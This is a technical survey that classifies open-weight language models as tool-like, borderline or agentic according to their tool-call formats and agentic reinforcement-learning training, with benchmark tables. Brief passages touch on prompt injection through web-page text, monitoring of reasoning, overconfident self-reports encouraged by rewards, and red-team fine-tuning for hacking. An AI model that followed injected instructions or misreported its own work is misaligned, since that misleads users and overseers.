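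The sorting doesn't count agent training that reached a model only through its teacher, so it treats these models like Llama 3.1. There is still a reasonable case for calling them agentic. If reinforcement learning taught the teacher how to work through a task, the student may have picked up the same habits, and most users would hardly care how it got them. Someone choosing a model for a safety guardrail should be more careful, since a student could also copy any preference for outcomes that the reward gave its teacher.

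Developers have a strong incentive to use distillation. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, the Qwen team reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning, using 17,920 GPU hours, and 74.4% with distillation, using 1,800 GPU hours. If other developers find the same, many small models that call tools well will have had no agentic reinforcement learning of their own.

The choice of teacher seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate R1, a tool-like teacher. In the Qwen team's comparison, it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, and 14.0% on BFCL v3, a function-calling test. Qwen3-0.6B, which had an agentic teacher and less than half as many parameters, scored 10.7% and 46.4%. This is only suggestive, because the two models may not have taken the function-calling test in the same format.

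### The same template at eight sizes

The Qwen team ran the same tests on all eight models, which share a template and most of their pre-training recipe.

| Qwen3 model | BFCL v3, thinking (%) | BFCL v3, direct (%) | AIME 2024, thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 46.4 | 44.1 | 10.7 |
| 1.7B | 56.6 | 52.2 | 48.3 |
| 4B | 65.9 | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| 8B | 68.1 | 60.2 | 76.0 |
| 14B | 70.4 | 61.5 | 79.3 |
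| 30B-A3B | 69.1 | 58.6 | 80.4 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 63.0 | 81.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 70.8 | 68.0 | 85.7 |

The smallest model scored 24 points below the largest on function calling and 75 points below it on mathematics. Apparently even a tiny model can learn the format of a tool call, but not how to solve the problem the call is for.

With thinking on, function-calling scores level off quickly as models get larger. Qwen3-8B is less than three points behind a model with about 30 times as many parameters. A buyer who looked only at this column might conclude that the smaller model is nearly as good an agent.

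Longer tasks suggest otherwise. Lyu and colleagues describe two benchmarks of this kind. The multi-turn part of BFCL-V4 has about 800 tasks, typically with 5 to 20 rounds of tool use, in settings such as trading and vehicle control. TAU-2 has about 300 customer service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Its simulated customer can also use tools, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions as well as take its own.

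*AgenticQwen-30B-A3B*, a summary of Alibaba's work on retraining small Qwen models as agents, gives average scores across these benchmarks. The retrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.4, more than double the score of the original Qwen model it was compared with. Qwen3-235B scored slightly higher than the retrained model, so on long tasks it scored at least about twice as high as the original small model, though the two were almost level on BFCL v3. The summary doesn't specify whether thinking was on, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

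A small difference in accuracy per step can become a large difference in how many long tasks a model finishes. Suppose a task takes 15 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 21%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but that ability probably improves with size too.

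Lyu and colleagues divided the work in their project along similar lines. They chose the 235-billion-parameter model to invent tasks and tools, citing its "strong agentic capabilities", and the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to simulate the user and the tools, which mostly involves short, simple answers.

A Qwen3 model's class doesn't predict how well it works as an agent. The 14-billion-parameter model is borderline and the 32-billion-parameter model is agentic, yet their function-calling scores are nearly the same. The 0.6-billion-parameter model is also borderline, but it would fail at most of the tasks the 14-billion-parameter model can do.

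### The July update

In July 2025, less than two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K2, Alibaba published new weights for its largest Qwen3 model. *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* reports that Alibaba split it into Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which answers without long reasoning, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which reasons first. Alibaba also released smaller 2507 models in separate Instruct and Thinking versions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that one of these, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, has no switch to turn its reasoning on or off.

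The two large models are provisionally agentic because they are updates of a model trained with agentic reinforcement learning. Alibaba may have repeated the post-training from the base checkpoint, in which case classifying them would require documentation of their own training. The smaller models are provisionally borderline because they descend from models trained by distillation. The experiments by Yu and colleagues support that caution, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 needed extra training before a code interpreter helped it.

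### Qwen3-Coder and the general models

Alibaba released the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder in the same month. The Decoder's *Qwen3 Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date* reports that Alibaba pre-trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, and used an older coding model to clean and rewrite the data.

The announcement is much more specific about agent training than the report on the general models. Qwen writes that it used "long-horizon RL (Agent RL)" to train the model to solve real-world tasks over many turns of tool use. One example is software repair, in which the model has to plan, call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. The main difficulty was running enough environments, so Qwen built a system that runs 20,000 in parallel. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Alibaba also released a scaffold called Qwen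 Code, adapted from Google's Gemini CLI.

Qwen3-Coder is agentic. It meets the training rule by its developer's own account, and it meets the interface rule because training over many turns of tool use requires a format for calling the tools.

The rules therefore don't separate the coding model from the general flagships, though declared purpose does. *Same Payload, Different Channel* calls Qwen3-235B a general model, although the model's developer documents agentic reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3-235B differ in the kind of agent training they received and probably in the amount. Qwen3-Coder was trained with a large system built for software work, while Qwen3-235B's documentation briefly describes unspecified tool tasks among more than 20 kinds of training.

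In Moonshot's no-thinking tests, Qwen3-235B scored lower with tools than without them, which would be odd for a model with a lot of practice working in code repositories. It still counts as agentic under the rules, but Qwen3-Coder is the better choice for a coding agent.

### The classes

All Qwen base checkpoints are tool-like. The table covers the other main releases up to the end of 2025.

| Release | Date | Tool-call format | Agentic reinforcement learning | Class |
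|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, all sizes | September 2024 | Yes, training implied | None described | Borderline, provisional |
| QwQ-32B | Early 2025 | Unconfirmed | Claimed by outsiders only | Unsorted |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | Yes | Yes, briefly described | Agentic |
| Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B, and 30B-A3B | April 2025 | Yes | None described, distilled | Borderline |
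| Qwen3-235B-A22B, Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 | July 2025 | Yes, as in April | Implied by the April version | Agentic, provisional |
| Smaller Qwen3 models marked 2507 | From July 2025 | Yes, as in April | Not disclosed | Borderline, provisional |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Agentic |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | September 2025 | Yes, training implied | Not disclosed | Borderline, provisional |

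Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B is the least certain of the sorted entries. *Same Payload, Different Channel* counts it as "agent-native", so agentic training is quite likely. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* mentions that, according to the thinking version's model card, a new algorithm called Group Sequence Policy Optimization made its reinforcement learning stable, but that isn't enough to determine its class.

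The table leaves out the Qwen2.5 mathematics and coding models, as well as models that read images, such as Qwen3-VL, because they need to be checked separately. Qwen3-Max, the largest Qwen3 model, isn't open-weight. Qwen3.5 and its successors belong with the releases of 2026.

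## What did Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss learn that earlier models did not?

Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss learned to carry a task through many turns with tools. Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) describe training Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 by rewarding attempts at such tasks according to how they turned out, and OpenAI implies that it did the same for gpt-oss. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 had learned to write tool calls, and R1 had learned to reason at length, but none of them had been trained this way on such tasks. Alibaba documented this training for the Qwen3 flagships, released in April 2025, in little more than a sentence. Kimi K2 and then GLM-4.5 followed in July, and gpt-oss on 5 August.

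All three models are agentic under the two rules. The case for gpt-oss is the weakest because OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training that the rules depend on.

### Invented tools and invented customers

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot followed DeepSeek-V3's architecture fairly closely and pre-trained on a similar amount of text, 15.5 trillion tokens. Its post-training differed much more from DeepSeek's.

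Moonshot explains in *Kimi K2* that ordinary text contains few examples of long tasks done with tools, and that cost, privacy and access make it hard to train on real systems. Moonshot therefore generated most of its training examples of tool use.

1. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub. They follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models. It then generated over 20,000 synthetic tools, starting from broad areas such as financial trading and robot control and working down to particular applications.
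2. It created thousands of agents, each consisting of a system prompt and a selection of tools.
3. It wrote tasks for each agent, from simple to complex. Every task came with a rubric, a list of what counts as success and which tool use to expect.
4. The agents attempted the tasks. Language models played the users, with different personalities and ways of talking, and a simulator replied to the tool calls.
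5. A language model acting as judge compared each trajectory with its rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones.

In an invented example, an agent works for a small travel firm and has a calendar, a flight search and a booking function. Its task is to move a client's trip to the following week. The client can't fly before noon, but the simulated user mentions this only when asked. The simulator tracks earlier actions, so a seat the agent has booked no longer appears in the next search. It also varies its replies, and sometimes a booking only partly succeeds. If the rubric requires the agent to check the calendar before paying, an agent that pays first fails, and its trajectory is left out of the training data.

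Moonshot's pipeline produced tens of thousands of examples. Meta had human annotators choose or edit its tool data for Llama 3.1 one message at a time, which limits how much data a company can make. Moonshot's data also included users who withhold information and tools that go wrong.

A simulator only imitates a tool, and nobody can check an invented booking system against a real one. Moonshot acknowledges this limit, so for coding tasks it added real sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the code runs and a test suite determines the result.

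Moonshot used all of this data for supervised fine-tuning. It describes the judge's filtering as large-scale rejection sampling, the method Meta used on some of its data. If Moonshot had stopped after supervised fine-tuning, Kimi K2 would be borderline, like Llama 3.1, despite its 23,000 tools.

### Reward for a working repair

Kimi K2 meets the training rule because of the next stage, reinforcement learning. Moonshot built a software environment from many GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes). Each task had a written problem and unit tests that a program could run.

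DeepSeek had done little of this with R1 because the tests took too long. Moonshot built a system that can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, so the GPUs can work on other attempts while one waits for a virtual machine. The system pauses the longest attempts and resumes them in the next round of training so they don't hold up the rest.

For each problem x, the previous version of the model makes K attempts, y₁ to y_K. Training then changes the parameters θ to make this quantity small:

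L(θ) = E[ (1/K) Σ ( r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ log( π_θ(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x) ) )² ]

Here r is the reward for an attempt and r̄ is the average reward of the K attempts. π_old and π_θ are the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model assign to the attempt, and τ is a positive constant that keeps the new version close to the old one. In a software task, yᵢ has to stand for a whole trajectory.

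The squared term is zero when the new probability equals the old one multiplied by e^((r − r̄)/τ). Suppose one attempt out of four passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, so the average reward r̄ is 0.25. If τ is 1, training pushes the probability of the successful attempt towards 2.1 times its old value and the probability of each failure towards 0.78 times. If τ is 0.5, the targets are 4.5 times and 0.61 times. If all four attempts pass or all four fail, the target probabilities are the same as the old ones. DeepSeek's GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, but then divides by the group's standard deviation.

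Kimi K2's joint training stage covered software repair, mathematics, logic puzzles, instruction following and safety. For requests without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own responses against written rubrics. Moonshot warns that these rubrics penalise hedging, so they may favour confident answers where cautious ones would be better. This would be a problem when an agent reports on its own work. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to detect factual claims unsupported by the context, and used its output as a reward.

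Moonshot doesn't disclose how many software tasks it used or how many turns they took. But it says the model improved "through interactions with real and synthetic environments" in this stage and describes long, multi-turn attempts, which is enough to satisfy the training rule.

### An agent that doesn't think for long

Kimi K2 shipped without a thinking mode. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot set a token budget for each attempt based on the type of task and penalised attempts that exceeded it, because it judged that long responses often don't justify the extra tokens outside reasoning problems. A model can therefore be agentic without long reasoning, and R1 shows that long reasoning alone doesn't make a model agentic.

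The GLM-4.5 Team (2025), a rival developer, tested Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold, OpenHands, with at most 100 rounds per problem. Kimi K2 solved 65.4% and R1-0528 solved 41.4%. R1-0528 did better on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, scoring 89.3% in the same team's tests, while Kimi K2 scored 69.6% in Moonshot's. R1-0528 has not yet been sorted into either class, so it may have had some training with tools, but its strength in mathematics didn't carry over to repairing software.

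Moonshot reported a score of 65.8% for Kimi K2 on SWE-bench Verified. A competitor's measurement of the same model came within half a point, which is some reassurance about the self-reported score.

SWE-bench Verified resembles the GitHub tasks that Kimi K2 trained on. Kimi K2 also outscored DeepSeek-V3-0324 (25.8%) and Qwen3-235B (20.9%) on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers programming languages other than Python. It scored 47.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.0%.

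The customer service tasks of TAU-2 are less like software repair. In Moonshot's tests, all without thinking, the models scored as follows.

| Model | Shop (%) | Airline (%) | Telephone company (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.6 | 56.5 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 69.1 | 39.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.0 | 26.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 74.8 | 54.5 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 81.8 | 60.0 | 57.0 |

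Kimi K2 scored only slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on retail tasks but twice as high on telecom tasks, in which the agent has to guide a customer who also has tools. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with simulated users, which may have prepared it for this. But the two models also differ in their pre-training data, so the result doesn't show that the simulated users caused the higher telecom score.

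Moonshot overstates these results when it describes Kimi K2 as substantially ahead of every rival on TAU-2 and on ACEBench, a test of tool calling. In its own figures, Claude Opus 4 is slightly ahead on TAU-2 overall, 67.6% to 66.1%, and GPT-4.1 is ahead on ACEBench, 80.1% to 76.5%. Moonshot also modelled its data pipeline on the one behind ACEBench, so one might have expected Kimi K2 to do better there.

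Moonshot also lists weaknesses. When a problem is hard or a tool's description is unclear, Kimi K2 may write too much and reach its output limit before it finishes the call. It can do worse when a user switches on tools that the task doesn't need. It also succeeds less often when it builds a complete software project from a single prompt than when it works in a scaffold.

### GLM-4.5 saw trajectories before post-training

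GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. A smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion. Zhipu developed both models with Tsinghua University, and users can turn thinking on or off.

Kimi K2 first met its synthetic trajectories in fine-tuning. GLM-4.5 met them earlier, in what the GLM-4.5 Team calls mid-training. This comes after pre-training on general text and uses medium-sized datasets on chosen subjects, including instructions. It had three parts:

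- code files from the same project joined into one document, together with related issues, pull requests and code changes;
- synthetic reasoning for problems in mathematics, science and programming contests;
- long documents and a large quantity of synthetic agent trajectories.

The team cut documents into pieces of 4,096 tokens in pre-training, then raised the limit to 32,768 for the code and 131,072 for the trajectories. Under the original limit, no training example could have contained both the beginning and the end of a long task.

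Mid-training doesn't involve reward, so it doesn't count towards the training rule. But it makes it less clear what counts as a base checkpoint, since a model can have seen many agent trajectories before post-training begins. The team publishes scores for the base model from the end of pre-training, before it has seen any instruction data.

### Three experts and one released model

GLM-4.5's post-training had two stages. The team first trained three expert models, for reasoning, agent work and general chat, each with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The experts then produced millions of examples, and the team trained the base model on them to get one model that could do all three jobs. The team calls this self-distillation. It kept a tool-use example only if the calls followed the format and the trajectory ended in the expected state.

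The agent expert practised on web search and software tasks. The web search questions required several steps of reasoning across several sources. An automatic process built some from networks of linked facts, and people helped make others by taking facts from web pages and obscuring some details. The software tasks came from GitHub issues and pull requests, with unit tests, as Moonshot's did.

The reward for a search task depended on whether the final answer was right, and the reward for a software task depended mainly on the tests. If the model wrote a badly formed tool call, the attempt stopped there and got no reward. The training loss counted only text the model had written, so the model read the tools' replies without being trained to predict them.

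The team's printed objective averages each attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward. That average is always zero, so the formula must leave out a term, presumably the probability of each attempt. The surrounding description still shows how the training worked.

Reinforcement learning on agent tasks is slow, so the team sped it up. After the expert had improved for a while, the team fine-tuned a fresh model on the expert's new responses instead of the original examples, then restarted reinforcement learning from that model with harder tasks. It also separated the GPUs that produce attempts from those that update the model, so that one slow software task didn't leave the other GPUs idle. Existing agent scaffolds could connect to the system directly, so the expert could practise in scaffolds like the ones people would later use.

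### Two ways to reward a function call

The GLM-4.5 Team used two kinds of reinforcement learning for function calling, and the training rule is meant to capture the difference between them.

In the step-wise kind, annotators had written the correct call for each step of a task. The model received the task and the earlier calls and wrote the next call. It scored 1 if the format was right and the function name, every argument and every value matched the annotation, and 0 otherwise.

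In end-to-end training, the model worked through the entire task. It received the real results of its tool calls, and in some tasks it had to question a simulated user. It earned a reward of 1 if every call had the right format and the task was complete at the end, as determined by fixed rules or a language model.

The step-wise and end-to-end rewards can disagree on the price-conversion repair. If the annotated first step is to run the failing test, a model that first searches for the code that handles prices gets 0 for that call from the step-wise reward, even though the search is sensible and the model may well finish the repair. The end-to-end reward gives it 1 if the repair works. The team criticized the step-wise method because the model can't explore or plan when the route is already fixed, but kept it because it teaches exact formatting.

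GLM-4.5's step-wise training was part of the final model's own reinforcement learning. For the end-to-end training, the team trained specialised experts and distilled them into the main model. Because the design used three experts, the search and software training also reached the main model through distillation.

GLM-4.5 is hard to sort because it learned from expert models. Qwen3's smaller models are borderline because they received agent training only through a teacher, and the same reasoning, applied strictly, would make GLM-4.5 borderline too. It still counts as agentic here because its experts were trained as steps in making this one release, and the developer describes their reinforcement learning as part of GLM-4.5's own training. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, imitated a separate, larger model. The distinction is thin, and it depends more on the developer's account of the process than on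 anything in the weights.

The classification also depends on how one interprets "self-distillation". If Zhipu had released the agent expert alone, it would clearly meet the training rule.

### A format made for code

GLM-4.5 uses a different tool-call format from most other models. Many models write a call's arguments in JSON, which puts text values between double quotation marks. The model has to put a backslash before any quotation mark inside a value and write each line break as `\n`. A coding agent that writes a 50-line file as one argument has to do this on nearly every line, and one mistake can make the whole call unreadable.

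The GLM-4.5 Team instead puts each argument's name and value between its own pair of tags, so the model can write almost all code exactly as it would appear in a file. The team reports that this reduced escape characters without making function calls less accurate. The fine-tuning examples used the format and reinforcement learning penalised departures from it, so GLM-4.5 easily passes the interface rule.

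### What GLM-4.5 scored

The GLM-4.5 Team reports scores of 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 70.1% on TAU-bench, an earlier version of TAU-2 with only shop and airline tasks. The TAU-bench score is the average of 79.7% on shop tasks and 60.4% on airline tasks. The team itself ran the tests below. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web.

| Test (%) | GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.5-Air | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) |
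|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench, shop | 79.7 | 77.9 | 73.9 | 80.5 |
| TAU-bench, airline | 60.4 | 60.8 | 51.2 | 60.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 70.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 37.5 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| BrowseComp | 26.4 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 14.7 |

GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 perform about equally well on software repair, where their scores differ by 1.2 points on 500 problems, well within chance. GLM-4.5 scored more than three times as high on web research. These results fit the published training details, since Zhipu documents reinforcement learning on web search, while Moonshot's detailed account covers only software. The web research gap could also come from GLM-4.5's ability to reason at length between searches, which Kimi K2 lacks.

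The team also found that GLM-4.5's BrowseComp score kept rising as it was allowed more turns. Agents can improve by gathering more information from their environment, much as reasoning models improve when they can write more.

The TAU-bench scores can't be compared with other developers' scores, because the team rewrote the instructions for the simulated customer. Under the new instructions, the customer gives out its information gradually, offers a name and postcode if asked for an order number it doesn't have, and must not end the conversation until the agent has dealt with every request. Some of these changes probably remove failures that the customer caused. The comparison among models in the table is still fair, because they all faced the same customer.

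In a more realistic test, the team had people work with each model on 52 programming tasks in the Claude Code scaffold. GLM-4.5 did better than Kimi K2 on 28 tasks, worse on 15 and equally well on 9. That difference is probably not luck, though it could be. GLM-4.5 was clearly better than Qwen3-Coder for these tasks and testers, with 42 wins, 6 losses and 4 ties. Tool calls succeeded 90.6% of the time for GLM-4.5, 86.2% for Kimi K2 and 77.1% for Qwen3-Coder. All of these models are agentic, so reliability can vary a lot within that class.

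### What OpenAI published about gpt-oss

gpt-oss comes in two sizes, 120b with about 117 billion parameters and 20b with about 21 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models that reason before they answer, and the user can set the effort to low, medium or high. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), post-training taught them to use three kinds of tool:

- a browser, with one function to search the web and another to open a page;
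- a Python notebook that remembers earlier results, so one piece of code can build on the last;
- any function that a developer describes in the prompt.

OpenAI trained the models to work with and without these tools, and published a basic scaffold for each.

The gpt-oss models use a message format called harmony, which has five roles. When instructions conflict, the model should rank them in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Text from a web page arrives in the tool role, which ranks last, so an instruction hidden in the page shouldn't override the user's request. OpenAI's published tests of this ranking cover conflicts among the top three roles, and both models mostly did worse on them than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

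Every message the model writes also belongs to a channel. The analysis channel holds reasoning, the commentary channel holds calls to developers' functions, and the final channel holds the answer for the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a short note to itself in the analysis channel, then sends the weather function a message in the commentary channel with the city's name in JSON. A marker signals the scaffold to run the call. The model can make several calls during one stretch of reasoning, as DeepSeek later trained V3.2 to do.

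OpenAI therefore documents both a format and training on it, and gpt-oss passes the interface rule.

### How gpt-oss scored with tools

These are OpenAI's results for the larger model at each level of effort.

| gpt-oss-120b (%) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, without tools | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 72.9 | 91.6 | 97.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
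| TAU-bench, shop | 49.4 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| TAU-bench, airline | 42.6 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified on the 477 of 500 problems that worked on its own systems. Depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved, gpt-oss-120b's score at high effort on the full set would be between 59.5% and 64.1%. That is in the same range as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, with a third of GLM-4.5's parameters. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% on the 477 problems.

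Tools raise the score on the mathematics problems by 22.5 points at low effort and 5.4 at high effort. Running code seems to make up for reasoning that the model didn't do. The score at high effort also had little room to improve.

Gains like these are a sign of training, since the small Qwen3 model that Yu and colleagues tested did worse with an interpreter until reinforcement learning taught it to use one well. The comparison is loose, because gpt-oss-120b is about 30 times larger than that model. However, at low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b had a lower programming contest rating with a terminal (1251) than without one (1366).

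### Which claim to the agentic class is weakest?

OpenAI makes the weakest claim. It says that it post-trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning "similar" to what it used for its closed model o3, and that this procedure teaches the models both to reason and to use tools. OpenAI also says in the model card's abstract that the training used large-scale distillation.

OpenAI describes the training data for gpt-oss as a wide range of problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. It doesn't disclose the environments, the rewards, the number of tool tasks or the usual number of turns. It also doesn't name the model that gpt-oss learned from in distillation, or say whether tool use came from that model or from reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, so that developers can monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

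| | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories for supervised training | Tens of thousands, simulated and real | Large quantities, from mid-training on | Not disclosed |
| Tasks for agentic reinforcement learning | GitHub issues, other multi-turn tasks | Web search, GitHub issues, function calls | Not disclosed |
| Reward on those tasks | Unit tests for software | Right answer, unit tests or task completed | Not disclosed |
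| Model that received the reward | The released model | Experts that the released model imitated | Not disclosed |

A strict reader could call gpt-oss borderline. The reinforcement learning that "teaches the model how to use tools" might have rewarded each tool call separately, which wouldn't count, or the skill might have come entirely from distillation, as it did for the small Qwen3 models.

OpenAI probably trained gpt-oss with agentic reinforcement learning, rewarding the final answer after the tools had responded. A notebook that remembers earlier results is useful only to a model that makes several calls in a row, and OpenAI taught gpt-oss to mix calls, results and reasoning before it gives a final answer. OpenAI was also able to do this kind of training. It used its in-house reinforcement learning system to train unreleased copies of gpt-oss-120b end to end on web browsing and hacking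 exercises, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It describes the agent training of those copies in more detail than that of the released model.

gpt-oss is therefore agentic, but the class is provisional. OpenAI's claim is also weaker than Alibaba's for the Qwen3 flagships, because Alibaba's one sentence at least mentions multiple turns and a real environment.

This gap in the record still matters to people who use the models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models. It included Moonshot's and Zhipu's newer models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, but OpenAI's entries were still the two gpt-oss models from 2025.

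| Release | Date | Tool-call format | Agentic reinforcement learning | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Agentic |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Yes | Yes, through its own experts | Agentic |
| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | Yes | Same account as GLM-4.5 | Agentic, provisional |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Yes | Implied | Agentic, provisional |

The classification of GLM-4.5-Air is provisional because Zhipu describes the post-training of both sizes together. If the smaller model had its own expert models, it belongs in the same class as GLM-4.5. If it learned from the larger model's experts, it should be borderline, like the small Qwen3 models.

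## Are any general-purpose models released in 2026 still tool-like?

Very few general-purpose models released in 2026 are tool-like. Every 2026 flagship whose developer has described its reinforcement learning in any detail is agentic, including Zhipu's GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Beam, from the American startup Reflection AI. Among finished models, the closest to an exception is a 0.9-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi, which is borderline. The clearly tool-like releases are base checkpoints and other snapshots from partway through training.

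Some well-known releases, such as DeepSeek V4, are still unclassified. High test scores suggest that some of them are agentic, but a score doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

### The order of GLM-5's training

GLM-5 came out early in 2026 with 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5, and 40 billion of them are active for each token. *GLM-5* (2026), by the GLM-5 Team at Zhipu and Tsinghua University, describes five stages of post-training.

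1. Supervised fine-tuning on chat, reasoning, coding and agent examples. The team kept trajectories that contained mistakes but left the mistaken passages out of the training loss, so the model could learn how to recover without learning the error.
2. Reasoning reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, code and "tool-integrated reasoning", in roughly equal shares.
3. Agentic reinforcement learning on software repair, command-line tasks and web search.
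4. General reinforcement learning for accuracy, instruction following, tone and writing. Fixed rules, reward models and language models acting as judges supplied the rewards.
5. Distillation, to restore skills that the sequence had eroded.

Going by the stage names, GLM-5's agent training begins at the third stage, but under the training rule it probably begins at the second. For tool-integrated reasoning, the team had outside annotators help write science problems that need external tools, and rewarded the model only for the right outcome. If the model calls a tool, reads the result and continues before answering, it is acting over several turns in an environment that responds. This is an inference, because the team doesn't describe the turns in this stage. DeepSeek's R1 had reasoning training and no agent training, whereas in GLM-5 the two seem to overlap.

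Training in sequence has a cost, because each stage optimises something different and earlier skills decay. In the fifth stage, checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. The student model writes a response, and each token gets an advantage of

A = log( p_teacher / p_student ),

where the two p's are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token. If the teacher's probability is 0.6 and the student's is 0.3, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's is 0.1 and the student's is 0.4, it is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. In the second stage the team needed 32 attempts at each problem, so that it could compare them with each other. Here the teacher provides the comparison, and one attempt is enough.

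The team says this recovers skills from the supervised fine-tuning, reasoning and general reinforcement learning stages. It does not list the agentic stage or explain the omission. Still, GLM-5 is easier to sort than its predecessor because it went through the agentic stage itself. GLM-4.5 learned its search and software skills from separate expert models.

### Attempts that outlast the model that began them

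As with GLM-4.5, the GLM-5 Team used one set of GPUs to produce attempts and another to update the model and periodically send over new weights, so a long software task can begin under one version of the model and end under a later one.

This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which assumes that the model it adjusts is close to the model that made the attempt. For each token, the team computes the ratio

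r = p_now / p_then,

where p_then is the probability that the model gave the token when it wrote it, and p_now is the probability that the current model gives it. If r falls outside a band around 1, training ignores the token. Suppose the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. A token whose probability has moved from 0.50 to 0.55 has a ratio of 1.1 and counts. One that has dropped from 0.50 to 0.30 has a ratio of 0.6 and doesn't.

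The team also discards attempts that began too many versions ago and attempts that failed because the sandbox crashed. Otherwise the model would lose reward for failures it didn't cause.

Training a model on single short answers rarely requires a setup like this, so a developer who describes one in such detail is unlikely to be using "agentic" only as a marketing term.

### Questions that a model can't answer from memory

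The team built more than 10,000 environments for the software tasks from real bug reports and fixes in nine programming languages. Agents wrote many of the command-line tasks. They based some of these on web pages, and each of those had to pass automatic checks before it entered the training set.

The search questions came from a network of facts that the team extracted from more than two million web pages. The team first removed any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, then any that an early search agent could solve in a few steps. Finally, another agent checked that each remaining question had one answer and that the evidence supported it.

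The first filter favors questions that models answer better with tools. If a model without tools has a 20% chance of answering a question on each attempt, the question remains after eight attempts about 17% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it remains about 66% of the time. Answering at once doesn't work for most of the remaining questions, so the reward goes to models that search.

The scaffold still matters after all this training. With the same weights, GLM-5 scored 55.3% on the web research test BrowseComp when its full history was in view and 62.0% when the scaffold kept only the five latest tool results and replaced the older ones with a short notice.

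GLM-5.2 is a later version of GLM-5, and Moonshot was already using it for comparison in July. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* gives it the same total and active parameter counts as GLM-5, which suggests an update rather than a new model. Its classification as agentic is provisional.

### Kimi K3 with and without tools

Moonshot released two models between Kimi K2 and K3. Kimi K2.5 came out in January. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report published in February, describes a "multimodal agentic model" trained with reinforcement learning on text and images together. With its Agent Swarm feature, the model can split a task into parts and run them at the same time. Kimi K2.6 was out by August. Both count provisionally as agentic because they descend from K2.

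Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across "general, agentic, and coding domains" and agent attempts up to a million tokens long, with sandboxes that keep their state between steps. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, this training used 51 million small virtual machines. K3 passes both rules.

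Moonshot's launch post, Kimi (2026), is one of the few places where a developer gives scores with and without tools for the same open model.

| Test (%) | With tools | Without tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroBench, hard questions about images | 41.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 56.0 | 43.5 | 12.5 |
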